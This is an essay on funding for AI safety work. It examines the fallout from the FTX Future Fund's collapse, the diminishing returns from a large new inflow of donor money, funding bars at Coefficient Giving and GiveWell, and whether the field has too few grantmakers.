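FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that the Fund would probably be unable to honor its commitments, as Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that the Fund had not yet paid. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money, and when he couldn't, he left the next day.

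Grantees who had already received their money could also have to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, the company's new managers could try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and they had two years to bring a claim. A lawyer told Howcroft that he had heard from about a dozen recipients of grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Some grantees gave up their grants without waiting for a demand. Topos Institute announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it was declining a $30,000 regrant for a research retreat, and The Logic reported that the University of Toronto was returning a grant of nearly $500,000 in full.

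Larger recipients settled. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risks, returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, which then housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, reached settlements in December 2023 and announced that it would spin off its projects. Batycka's *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried's fraud revelation* reports that Effective Ventures repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. That is about a sixth of the $160 million the Fund had awarded by September 2022. For many smaller grantees, the uncertainty lasted until the deadline for claims passed in November 2024.

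Nobody counted the people who changed careers because of the surge. One guess from within the field is that hundreds made sacrifices, such as leaving well-paid jobs to start AI safety organizations, that they would not have made without FTX's money. CG, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $753,162 to support career transitions for individual grantees and made separate grants to affected organizations.

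CG (then Open Philanthropy) could not simply take over the Fund's grants. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky (2022) announced on November 10 that CG was pausing most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, and would raise its funding bar. More projects would be competing for its money, which had shrunk with Meta's share price. A later Open Philanthropy review says that its available assets fell by half, then recovered half of the loss. The two largest sources of money for this work therefore shrank at about the same time.

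Readers disagreed about whether a higher bar was right. Jakob, one of them, argued that CG should spend more for a year or so, because there were suddenly many projects that a trusted team had vetted and that were already underway. James Ozden replied that the Fund had vetted them when money was abundant, so some would not deserve support now that it was scarce. He added that three months of funding to wind down might be kinder and cheaper than another year of mediocre work. Ozden's view follows from having less to spend. Jakob is also right that stopping projects halfway is wasteful, which is a reason to be slower to start them during a surge.

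The pause lasted only until about the end of December, according to Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. The higher bar for grants remained. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of AI safety, was so unsure of its income that it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its own bar.

### How far the precedent carries

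The Future Fund showed that a handful of people with plenty of outside help can commit more than $100 million in a few months. But its surge was small compared with what may be coming, and the AI safety field has never tried to absorb money at the rate donors may soon offer it. The Fund's $20 million for AI over four months is equivalent to $60 million a year, or about $150,000 for each of the roughly 400 people then working in AI safety. The low estimate of the new money is $1.9 billion a year, or about $1.4 million for each of the field's 1,400 people today, which is nine times as much per person. Even if every dollar the Fund committed had gone to AI safety, the yearly figure would have been just under $1 million per person.

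The new money should be safer to rely on than the Future Fund's. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and a jury convicted him. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so its founders and staff will be able to sell their shares on the open market as the lock-up ends. A fall in the share price would not by itself allow anyone to reclaim gifts they had already made. The Fund depended mainly on one man, whereas Anthropic's money will come from seven founders and perhaps thousands of employees, who are unlikely to all change their minds at once. The field is also more than three times as large and has more organizations that have handled big grants.

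A thousand donors who all hold the same stock are not much more diversified than one. If Anthropic's share price fell by 80%, the founders' pledges and the staff's unsold shares would lose value together, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would probably fall too. Money already converted to cash or a mix of other investments, including money in a donor-advised fund (DAF) that has sold its shares, would avoid most of the loss. A three-year promise backed by unsold shares would be fully exposed, and an organization that had hired people because of such a promise would be in much the same position as Kettnaker was in October 2022.

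## The funding bar and diminishing returns

Even if the shares hold their value, each extra dollar will achieve less as more money arrives, because funders generally pay for the best projects first. In principle, a funder ranks every opportunity by expected good per dollar and works down the list until the budget runs out. The last grant funded sets the bar. A bigger budget funds more of the list, so the bar falls.

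Coefficient Giving (CG) did something close to this after FTX collapsed. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months to protect the long-term future, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would have chosen it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a grant, placing the first million dollars well above the second. Then they sorted the list into tiers and chose a cut-off that would let spending double before it was on course to use up their capital within about 20 years.

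A ranking like this shows which grants to drop, but not how much better the best ones are than the worst. A marginal grant, at the funding bar, may do far less good than an inframarginal one, well above it. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published invented but typical examples of grants it would make at different budgets. With $100,000 for six months, it might have paid a theoretical computer scientist $55,000 for a year's research on how advanced models could fail. With $10 million, it might also have given a PhD student $2,000 to present a paper at a prestigious conference, even though the fund's managers didn't think the research was particularly valuable. A donor who gave the last few thousand dollars of the $10 million would be funding the conference trip.

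### How quickly returns might fall

In a simple model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *S*^−η, where *S* is yearly spending and η measures how quickly returns diminish. If η = 1, a tenfold increase in spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a tenth. If η = 0.5, it cuts the value to 1/√10, or about a third.

Total good still rises in both cases. At η = 0.5, it is proportional to the square root of spending, so ten times the money does about 3.2 times as much good, and the average dollar does twice as much good as the marginal one. At η = 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If spending rose to ten times today's level, the added money would do 48% as much good per dollar as today's marginal dollar at η = 0.5, and 26% as much at η = 1.

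The table starts from current spending of $1.6 billion a year and adds the low and high estimates of new money. The middle row matches the earlier example of a field with a fixed number of people.

| η | Value of an extra dollar at $3.5 billion a year | At $7.2 billion | At $16 billion | Spending at which the value halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% of today's | 47% | 32% | $6.4 billion |
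| 0.7 | 58% | 35% | 20% | $4.3 billion |
| 1 | 46% | 22% | 10% | $3.2 billion |

The last column shows the field's absorptive capacity for a funder who would accept half of today's return. The figure in the top row is twice that in the bottom row, and nobody has measured η for AI safety. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that cost-effectiveness "maybe" scales with the inverse of the amount invested, which corresponds to η = 1.

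Groups that Good Ventures, CG's main source of money, would not support provide a rough estimate of η. At the end of 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* guessed that many of these groups could reach only about 25% of the available money. It put their funding bar at 1.5 to 3 times the usual level in a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder. If their opportunities were as plentiful as everyone else's, a fourfold difference in money corresponded to a 1.5- to 3-fold difference in the value of a dollar, so η is between 0.3 and 0.8. If they had fewer opportunities, η would be higher. Both inputs are guesses, so this range is only a little better than the rule of thumb.

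### Did Coefficient Giving triple its grants without losing quality?

Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at CG, reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same as grantmaking grew, both for the best grants and for the marginal ones. According to his *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), the technical team tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The final totals were $46 million and $157 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

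This would mean that η was about zero if only the amount of money had changed, as the model assumes. But CG also had three times as many people looking for grants to make, and better AI models had made experimental safety work more tractable, so there was more worth funding. CG had also started from a low base. *New roles on my team*, an earlier recruitment post by the head of its technical safety grants, put the previous year's total at about $25 million and said that giving was far below where it should settle and could readily double. Many of the projects that CG funded in 2025 may therefore have been the kind it should have been funding already. A funder can catch up like this once without lowering its standards, but that doesn't mean it could triple its giving again.

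The rating is also weak evidence. Mendel was trying to recruit grantmakers, gave no method for the comparison, and was judging grants that were mostly less than a year old. One commenter, who had criticized CG and then talked with its staff, thought most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest technical parts of alignment in detail. If so, a steady rating shows mainly that CG kept finding the kind of work it already liked.

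Global health offers better evidence on self-rating, because Coefficient Giving (CG) and GiveWell have assessed samples of each other's grants. CG's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the two nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, with CG's estimates 1.11 times GiveWell's. For CG's own grants, CG's estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and roughly three times GiveWell's in 2025.

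This shows how unstable such ratings are. It doesn't prove that CG overrates its own grants, because different researchers had looked at different grants and GiveWell is generally more skeptical of risky policy and research projects. The disagreement grew by a factor of 2.4 between the two exercises. If η were 0.7, growth from $46 million to $157 million would have cut the value of a marginal dollar by the same factor, and CG could easily have missed a decline that large.

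Growth since then has been even faster. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported commitments for a broader category of technical safety, security and field-building. These were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. These figures make the $1.2 billion estimate of CG's AI spending, which looked too high earlier, more believable. The estimate is hard to fit within the $2 billion that CG expected to give to all causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), but some commitments cover several years, such as the $68 million that the research group Epoch AI is getting over three years.

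Sixfold growth in two years would cut the value of a marginal dollar to 41% of its initial level if η = 0.5 and to 17% if η = 1, unless the number of good opportunities also grew. CG says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about, but it hasn't estimated how much the value of the marginal ones has fallen.

### Different donors face different bars

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it could typically direct outside donors to giving opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. One reason is that Good Ventures won't fund some strong groups. Another is that some groups want to limit their dependence on it. If a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

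CG had a reason to be optimistic because it was looking for donors, although the claim also makes CG's own marginal grants look worse. More importantly, the claim compares hand-picked gifts with a marginal grant, so it applies only to the first outside money. The advantage would disappear once spending on these neglected groups had grown 2- to 5-fold if η = 1, or 4- to 25-fold if η = 0.5. New donors with fewer restrictions than Good Ventures could therefore do unusually well at first, even if the field as a whole were close to its capacity.

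### The bar since 2022

CG's ranking exercise quantified the higher bar Karnofsky had announced when FTX collapsed. Only about 40% of the previous 18 months' grantmaking, by value, was clearly above the new bar. Another 30% would qualify under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. CG's best guess was that it would have granted 55% of the money under the new bar. It still expected its total spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

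The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5. Its funding threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that as donations ran short. The applications had also improved. The fund estimated that by then it would have spent $7.5 million in six months at the old threshold of 2.0. Before November 2022, it had never received enough applications above 2.0 to spend at that rate. The fund's scores don't measure good per dollar, so they can't be converted into a value for η.

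CG's bar for AI safety still excluded some useful work in May 2026, when Muehlhauser (2026) appealed for more staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. One commenter replied that five organizations, including METR, could each absorb another $10 million and do some good with it. Muehlhauser, who leads some of CG's AI grantmaking, answered that such groups might still have funding gaps because some wanted money from other donors, some were waiting for a busy grantmaker, and some could do good with more money but not enough to clear the bar. Doing more good than harm is a much lower standard than beating the next-best grant. Even by that standard, the five groups' $50 million would be only about 3% of the field's yearly spending.

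Neither funder seems to have published a figure for its AI safety funding bar in late 2026. In September, Coefficient Giving still expected to reject many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August because its managers wanted to do other work. *Closing the LTFF* says that up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining money will go out under the managers' oversight, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round whose organizers expect to distribute $15–25 million the first time. Coefficient Giving's faster spending may mean that its bar has fallen, but an increase in strong projects could also explain it.

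### Global health as a comparison

Global health funders do publish their bars. Until July 2026, Coefficient Giving (CG) required a health grant to do at least about 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone earning $50,000 a year. It then halved the requirement to 1,000 times, equivalent to saving a year of healthy life for $100. It made the change as it raised its 2026 gift to GiveWell's recommended programs from $175 million to $1 billion (CG, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell had lowered its own bar earlier in the year, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark.

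GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) says that its grants are likely to grow from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. That is a 2.4-fold increase in spending, with a threshold one quarter lower, which gives an η of about 0.33. If AI safety had a similar η, the field could absorb a large funding surge with only a modest drop in its threshold.

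But GiveWell attributes only about $90 million of this year's grants to the lower threshold. Without the change, it would presumably have spent about $910 million, so lowering the bar by a quarter raised spending by only about 10%, which gives an η of about 3. Nearly all the growth in spending came from finding more grants above the old bar. The lower estimate, 0.33, includes all the new opportunities that GiveWell found with a research team that had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, as well as gaps left by cuts in government aid. The higher estimate reflects only the grants available just below the old bar, which GiveWell had only part of a year to find.

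AI safety may have a harder time absorbing more funding because most of its work is research or advocacy. CG thinks returns fall more slowly for GiveWell than for CG's own health work, partly because health program delivery is easier to expand than advocacy or scientific research.

### Creating projects above the bar

GiveWell's experience fits an argument that Berger made in his annual letter in March 2026. CG had long tried to equalize marginal returns by moving money from areas where the next dollar did less to areas where it did more. Berger still accepts that logic, but with nearly every CG fund getting a bigger budget, he wants staff to spend less time on marginal trade-offs and more on creating ambitious projects. Many of CG's best grants were far above its bar, but nobody could have ranked them beforehand because the projects didn't exist until staff recruited a founder or helped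 build an organization.

In Mendel's example, the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to pay for computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and then to Theorem, a company that develops mathematical checks for software. CG has since approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

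In the model, projects like these raise the value of an extra dollar at every level of spending. If they doubled that value, the field could spend twice as much at η = 1, or four times as much at η = 0.5, without lowering the bar. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a large surge must lead to poor grants, but it depends on how many such projects funders can create.

The work is slow, and Muehlhauser says CG had to close an open request for proposals to make time for it, so some people with unsolicited ideas presumably lost the chance to propose them. Berger warned that CG's AI giving might not grow much in 2026 for the same reason, but its commitments in technical safety, security and field-building ended up on track to almost triple.

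Berger's examples are also successes chosen in hindsight. In 2019, CG made a first grant of $250,000 to a student-run side project that became MATS, the researcher training program. That grant turned out very well, but Berger doesn't say how many similar grants failed, and without that number it is impossible to estimate the average return on creating new organizations.

He himself raises another objection, that a funder with a strategy can start treating grantees like subcontractors. A simple bar leaves more room for ideas the funder would never have had. The August 2026 announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, argues for accepting applications from anyone at any time because this turns up projects that nobody thought to request. But the new fund started with only about $1 million and its grants are usually under $150,000,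 so it can't do much to balance CG's strategy.

### Giving before the surge

If the bar is going to fall, a dollar should do more good now than later. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, December 2025) argues this using the example of a donor with $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from everyone else this year and $10 million next year. If the donor gives everything now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits the gift evenly over the two years, it gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to the charity's funding if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

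If η = 1 and nothing else about the charity changes, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next. If η = 0.5, it does about three times as much.

CG notes that organizations need time to plan and hire, and the Transformative AI Fund adds that new groups have to exist before they can absorb large grants.

Kaufman's tenfold jump was an illustration, and the actual increase in 2026 was smaller, with many Anthropic employees still unable to give away most of their shares. The rise in CG's commitments from $351 million to about $1 billion would make a 2025 dollar worth almost three times a 2026 dollar at η = 1, or 1.7 times at η = 0.5. By spending earlier, CG also reduces the advantage that other early donors would have had.

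Donors can also earn money by investing while they wait. Anyone who held Anthropic shares from March to November 2026 roughly tripled their money. That gain was enough to match the benefit of giving early in Kaufman's example at η = 0.5, but few donors could have bought the shares, and nobody could count on such a rise.

A more general problem is that the surge may not come. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the expected money for its health causes as the product of three very uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to those causes. The same applies to AI safety. Suppose there is only a 50% chance of the $10 million in Kaufman's example, and otherwise the charity gets another $1 million. Money saved for next year would then have a 50% chance of being very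 useful, so the advantage of giving now falls from almost ninefold to about 1.7-fold at η = 1, and from threefold to about 1.4-fold at η = 0.5.

*We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This is reasonable for computing time or a study that ends when the money does, but less convincing for salaries, because a charity that hires ten people this year has to pay them next year too.

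## Whether there are too few grantmakers

A few dozen grantmakers choose the projects that receive most of the money in AI safety, and many of them think there should be far more grantmakers. Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hoped to give or invest tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of this money was held up because very few people could find and vet projects. If he is right, the field could ease its main bottleneck cheaply by hiring more grantmakers. The job description for the global catastrophic risk (GCR) posts he was advertising, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, offered starting pay of up to $319,500. A hundred more grantmakers at that salary would cost about $32 million a year, or roughly 1% of a $3 billion budget.

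### What the work involves

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes passive grantmaking, in which the grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it and writes a recommendation that senior colleagues can support. The grantmaker can also change the grant by asking for a different budget, holding back the second half of the money until the applicant reaches certain milestones, suggesting a hire or pushing for a bigger plan. The recommendation has to be persuasive because a project that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months in one part of the field may not look that way to a chief executive with many other duties.

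In active grantmaking, the grantmaker first works out which dangers matter most and who is already working on them, mostly by reading and talking to people. The grantmaker then describes an organization that could fill a gap in that work, finds someone able to run it, persuades that person to do so, and helps with the first plans and hires. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard of AI companies, technology for checking that countries keep to an agreement, and more specialized outside auditors.

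All this takes far more time per dollar than assessing an application, because most of the work comes before an application exists. Some searches presumably end without a founder, after the grantmaker has spent weeks on them without making a grant. Renewing a grant to a well-known group is much quicker, since the funder already has a record to judge.

The number of grantmakers needed also depends on the size of the grants. Astralis Foundation expects to give about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals on what countries other than the US and China can do, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. If the average were $500,000, it would have to choose and check 20 projects. Coefficient Giving (CG) gave 16 times as much, $160 million, to one organization, Resolution, in a single grant.

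Grants to new organizations don't always take long to approve, either. Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal in mathematics, though, and few founders are as easy to vet.

Hazell worked at CG for two and a half years before joining Astralis. He guesses that he spent a third of his time at CG advising grantees, writing strategy memos, introducing people to each other and helping to hire other grantmakers, rather than on either kind of grantmaking.

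### How many there are and how much each one handles

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He said he had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes. His estimate rose to perhaps 70 to 90 when he included program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a set of best guesses compiled in the summer of 2026, lists roughly 110 AI safety staff at 11 funders, including 70 at CG and 13 at Longview Philanthropy. Not all of them are grantmakers, so the list is broadly consistent with Hazell's wider count. The 11 funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting, or around $16 million per staff member. The amount per person varied widely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give about $4 million per person,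 while the OpenAI Foundation had two people for an estimated $250 million.

If 30 to 60 grantmakers handle $1 billion a year, each handles $17 million to $33 million. At that rate, a field spending $3 billion would need 90 to 180 grantmakers. But CG's technical safety team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, according to Mendel, and its $140 million that year comes to about $47 million each. The table applies these rates to $3 billion and to the $7.2 billion the field would spend under the high estimate of new money.

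| Money per grantmaker per year | Grantmakers for $1 billion | For $3 billion | For $7.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 million (60 people today) | 60 | 180 | 432 |
| $33 million (30 people today) | 30 | 90 | 216 |
| $47 million (CG's technical team) | 21 | 64 | 153 |

At the technical team's rate, the field could spend $3 billion a year with about as many grantmakers as Hazell's upper estimate. At the other two rates, it would need three times as many as it has. Hazell worked out from archived staff lists that CG's program staff for catastrophic risks grew 2- to 2.5-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26–36% a year. At that pace, tripling the number of grantmakers would take 3.6 to 4.8 years.

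Workload per person can also change quickly. CG's commitments are nearly tripling in 2026, so each person there is now moving more money than in 2025, unless its staff has grown as fast.

Muehlhauser predicted that a new AI grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that with one fewer hire, that money usually sits in an account for another year. The job description gave a lower figure, an average of more than $10 million a year per grantmaker, but added that many had moved over $50 million in their first year.

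These sums overstate what a recruit adds. A colleague would probably have found time for some of the same grants, especially the renewals, and unspent money can still be granted the following year. If a dollar granted next year does 80% as much good as a dollar granted now, leaving $30 million idle for a year is equivalent to losing $6 million. That is still about 19 times the top salary on offer, so the case for hiring holds even after a large discount, provided that the extra grants are good ones.

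A grantmaker can also add expertise. One of Mendel's colleagues said that without him CG would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), because the colleague knew much less about those areas.

### Could funders give more to groups they already know?

In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander said that five groups could each use another $10 million and asked why CG would leave money idle instead of sending it to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had sometimes hired him, hires people who know the field to spend a month or two recommending millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that if this works, CG should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too hard for temporary evaluators, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

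Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that CG had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind. More staff would address only two of the reasons Muehlhauser gave for the remaining gaps: some groups were still waiting to be assessed, and others had found new uses for money since their last grant but CG could not recheck every grantee every few months. He gave no proportions, so it isn't clear how much of Alexander's $50 million was held up by a shortage of grantmakers.

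Muehlhauser replied that CG was already happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees. He knew of information that made him doubtful about some of the others, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have decided differently. A reader suggested that CG tell the fund which applicants it had doubts about and which it merely lacked time for.

His more important reply was that the fund's evaluators almost always respond to applications, whereas his team's new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. Alexander's argument still largely holds for passive grantmaking. Experienced people can choose among existing groups without permanently joining a funder, and Lightcone Commons, which lets donors defer to outside evaluators, has already decided its first round of grants.

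### Is the field already well staffed?

Marcus Abramovitch doubted that there was a shortage. He divided about 1,400 people working on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organization has ten staff, that is about three organizations per grantmaker, and many of the grants are renewals that need little review.

A CG grantmaker posting as cb replied that this was the wrong ratio. cb argued that the relevant number was how many people *could* be working on AI safety if someone funded them, since much of CG's work consists of drawing such people in. Abramovitch, unconvinced, answered that many people would put that number at nearly everyone alive, and that a funder with plenty of money and few projects might do better to send some of its grantmakers to run projects.

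His ratio is good evidence that today's field has enough people to review its grants, but a surge would change their work. If the field grew to the 7,500 people that $3 billion a year might pay for, 50 grantmakers would each be responsible for 150 people, or about 15 organizations of ten, which might be manageable if most grants were renewals. But the field would first have to add 6,100 people. If they all joined new ten-person organizations over three years, each grantmaker would have to help start about four organizations a year. The true number would be lower because existing groups could take many of the recruits, but this would still be much more work than looking after three grantees.

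### Could grantmakers investigate less?

The commenter Buhl had the impression that CG was short of grantmakers because it investigated each grant so thoroughly, and asked why it didn't lower that standard before hiring more people. If a grantmaker who spends half as long on each grant can make twice as many, the total good rises as long as the average grant loses less than half its value. The main danger is that hurried grantmakers will fund something harmful. Another commenter cited CG's grant to OpenAI as a decision that looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

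Funders have since moved in Buhl's direction. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, they were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. By September, CG had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Most of its grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. CG still described staff time as its main constraint. It didn't report how often the quicker process leads to mistakes, and it is too early to know whether most of these grants were mistakes.

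### Does active grantmaking work?

Aaron Scher asked when it would *not* be a good time to hire more grantmakers, since nearly every organization thinks it needs more staff. He gave four cases.

| Strong applicants | Money | What Scher thought grantmakers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Little | Decide who gets priority, which matters but may not take many people |
| Many | Plenty | Fund most applicants with a fairly low bar; perhaps hire more people to handle demand and screen out harmful projects |
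| Few | Little | Do direct work, help create stronger applicants, or raise money |
| Few | Plenty | Perhaps stop hiring and move to direct work, unless they can create good projects themselves |

Scher thought the last row came closest to CG's situation. In that case, the value of another grantmaker depends mainly on whether active grantmaking works. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard, because most attempts to build a field are. He wanted much more evidence before he would consider taking such a job. Funding ordinary training and recruitment programs might be a better use of the money.

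Statements from Coefficient Giving (CG) fit two different rows. Its hiring announcement says that it has more promising opportunities than it can evaluate, which fits the second row, with many strong applicants and plenty of money. But Muehlhauser wrote that CG had turned to active grantmaking because many critical gaps had attracted no good applications, which fits the last row. Both may be true in different parts of the field, but the remedies differ. More assessors, who could be part-time or temporary, would help with a queue of good proposals, while a lack of good proposals calls for people who can spot a gap and recruit a founder, and they are much harder to find.

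Jay K, replying to Scher, thought the second row might be right and that a low bar would save less work than it seemed to. Each grant brings legal risk and administrative work that depend little on its size, and grantmakers have to check each one against donors' rules about what they will fund.

Buhl had a more specific doubt about active grantmaking. From some experience of helping to start projects, Buhl thought that founding one organization yourself usually does more good than getting other people to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision and to find someone talented enough who isn't already doing something just as useful. Muehlhauser reported strong success with active grantmaking so far, much of it involving founders from outside his team's immediate networks. Hazell said that many of the most impressive results he knew of were too sensitive to publish, so outsiders mostly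 have to judge by a few public successes such as Theorem and MATS.

CG could settle much of this with its own records. It could list every project its staff tried to start in a given year, including searches that found no founder, along with the hours spent and what became of each project two or three years later. Comparing these with unsolicited proposals from the same year would show which did more good per hour of staff time. That matters more than good per dollar while money is plentiful.

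CG could find out whether it has a queue of good proposals by paying outsiders to assess a random sample of those it rejected or delayed for lack of time. If most met the bar for funding, CG would be short of assessors. Buhl's question needs a different test, in which one person investigates each proposal briefly and another investigates it in full. If they rarely disagreed, the longer investigations would be mostly wasted.

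### Why 1,500 applications did not fill the posts

In June, a commenter posted a rejection letter for the jobs Muehlhauser had advertised. According to the letter, CG had received more than 1,500 applications. CG's announcement mentioned at least ten jobs, so each may have drawn up to 150. Only a few weeks earlier, CG had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. Several commenters felt misled, and one strongly doubted that there were fewer than ten qualified candidates for each job.

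The number of applications is weak evidence either way, since CG had encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they were qualified. The letter said the candidates who stood out already knew the field, proposed well-reasoned projects and did well on a short assignment. When Mendel received his offer in 2024, he was the only candidate still under consideration. His team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather stay in research. A critic of CG who sent it about ten names found that many of those people didn't want to leave their current work but would be interested in regranting, which they could do alongside it.

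Robi Rahman asked why CG didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice said no. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that often no other candidate met its hiring bar, which it kept high partly because managers' time was scarce. Mendel expected his team to lower its bar slightly. He feared lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term harm but acknowledged that CG might be getting this tradeoff wrong.

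By Muehlhauser's figures, hiring a mediocre grantmaker who moved $15 million of otherwise idle money to decent projects would be much better than leaving the post empty. The high hiring bar therefore makes sense only if weaker recruits would make harmful grants or take up a lot of their managers' time.

New grantmakers might take up managers' time because, according to Hazell, a busy manager has trouble checking their judgment quickly and mistakes can be serious. A researcher's work, by contrast, can be reviewed before anyone relies on it. Funders are therefore slow to hire grantmakers and to let new ones work alone. He thought the shortage was worse among people with perhaps six or more years' experience who could manage others, set strategy and build teams.

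Alexander took this to mean that all grantmakers had to be senior, and complained that CG's appeals should have said so. Hazell and Muehlhauser corrected him. Muehlhauser named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired straight from university or around the time of graduate school, and who had moved a lot of money within 18 months. A reader noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser could take on only so many junior people without more managers. Rahman proposed hiring more managers, whom CG finds hardest to recruit.

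### Hiring and training since mid-2026

CG did make one prominent senior hire that summer, and such a hire can make room for several junior ones. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser and build a new team. CG expected each new grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to its advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

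The hire also took Watney away from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he had co-founded and was helping to run, and which CG had supported from early on. People who can lead a grantmaking team can often lead an organization, and Hazell thought it might be a close call which does more good.

Coefficient Giving (CG) was also advertising for recruiters in August, including headhunting specialists. In its September update, CG said it was hiring aggressively but didn't say how many grantmakers it had hired. CG also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people who want to found AI safety organizations. If good founders come forward on their own, grantmakers can spend less time looking for them. The Transformative AI Fund started with a new full-time team.

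Training more grantmakers is harder than training policy researchers, according to *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, a discussion among three people at a writing residency. Policy research is mostly public, so anyone can study good examples, but grantmakers explain their reasoning in internal memos, which funders keep private partly because they worry about how journalists would use them. The three proposed a fellowship in which trainees would read those memos, help a grantmaker with daily work and learn to write calls for proposals.

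Some training of this kind already exists. Hazell mentioned the Astra fellowship as a way for people to find out whether the work suits them. In May, Sophie Kim was looking for grantmakers to help write a course called AI Safety Grantmaking Fundamentals for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Peter Slattery suggested giving more people small or part-time grantmaking budgets, then giving larger ones to those who did well. This would test their judgment on real decisions, but a grant's results can take years to appear, so funders would have to promote people largely on the quality of their reasoning.

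Recruiting grantmakers from other fields might be quicker. Very few AI safety grantmakers seem to have made grants in ordinary philanthropy. A reader of the Inkhaven discussion argued that skills such as evaluating proposals and managing a set of grants carry over well, but another person replied that active grantmaking depends more on knowing AI safety. Recruits from outside could start with renewals and routine checks, which would give people who know the field more time to look for founders.

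## The supply of researchers, mentors and founders

The field needs people to do the work that grantmakers fund. A common route into AI safety research is an introductory course, then a research fellowship, then a first job, and some people go on to lead a team. Donors can pay for more course places within months, but it takes years to train the team leaders who train everyone else.

### From a first course to leading a team

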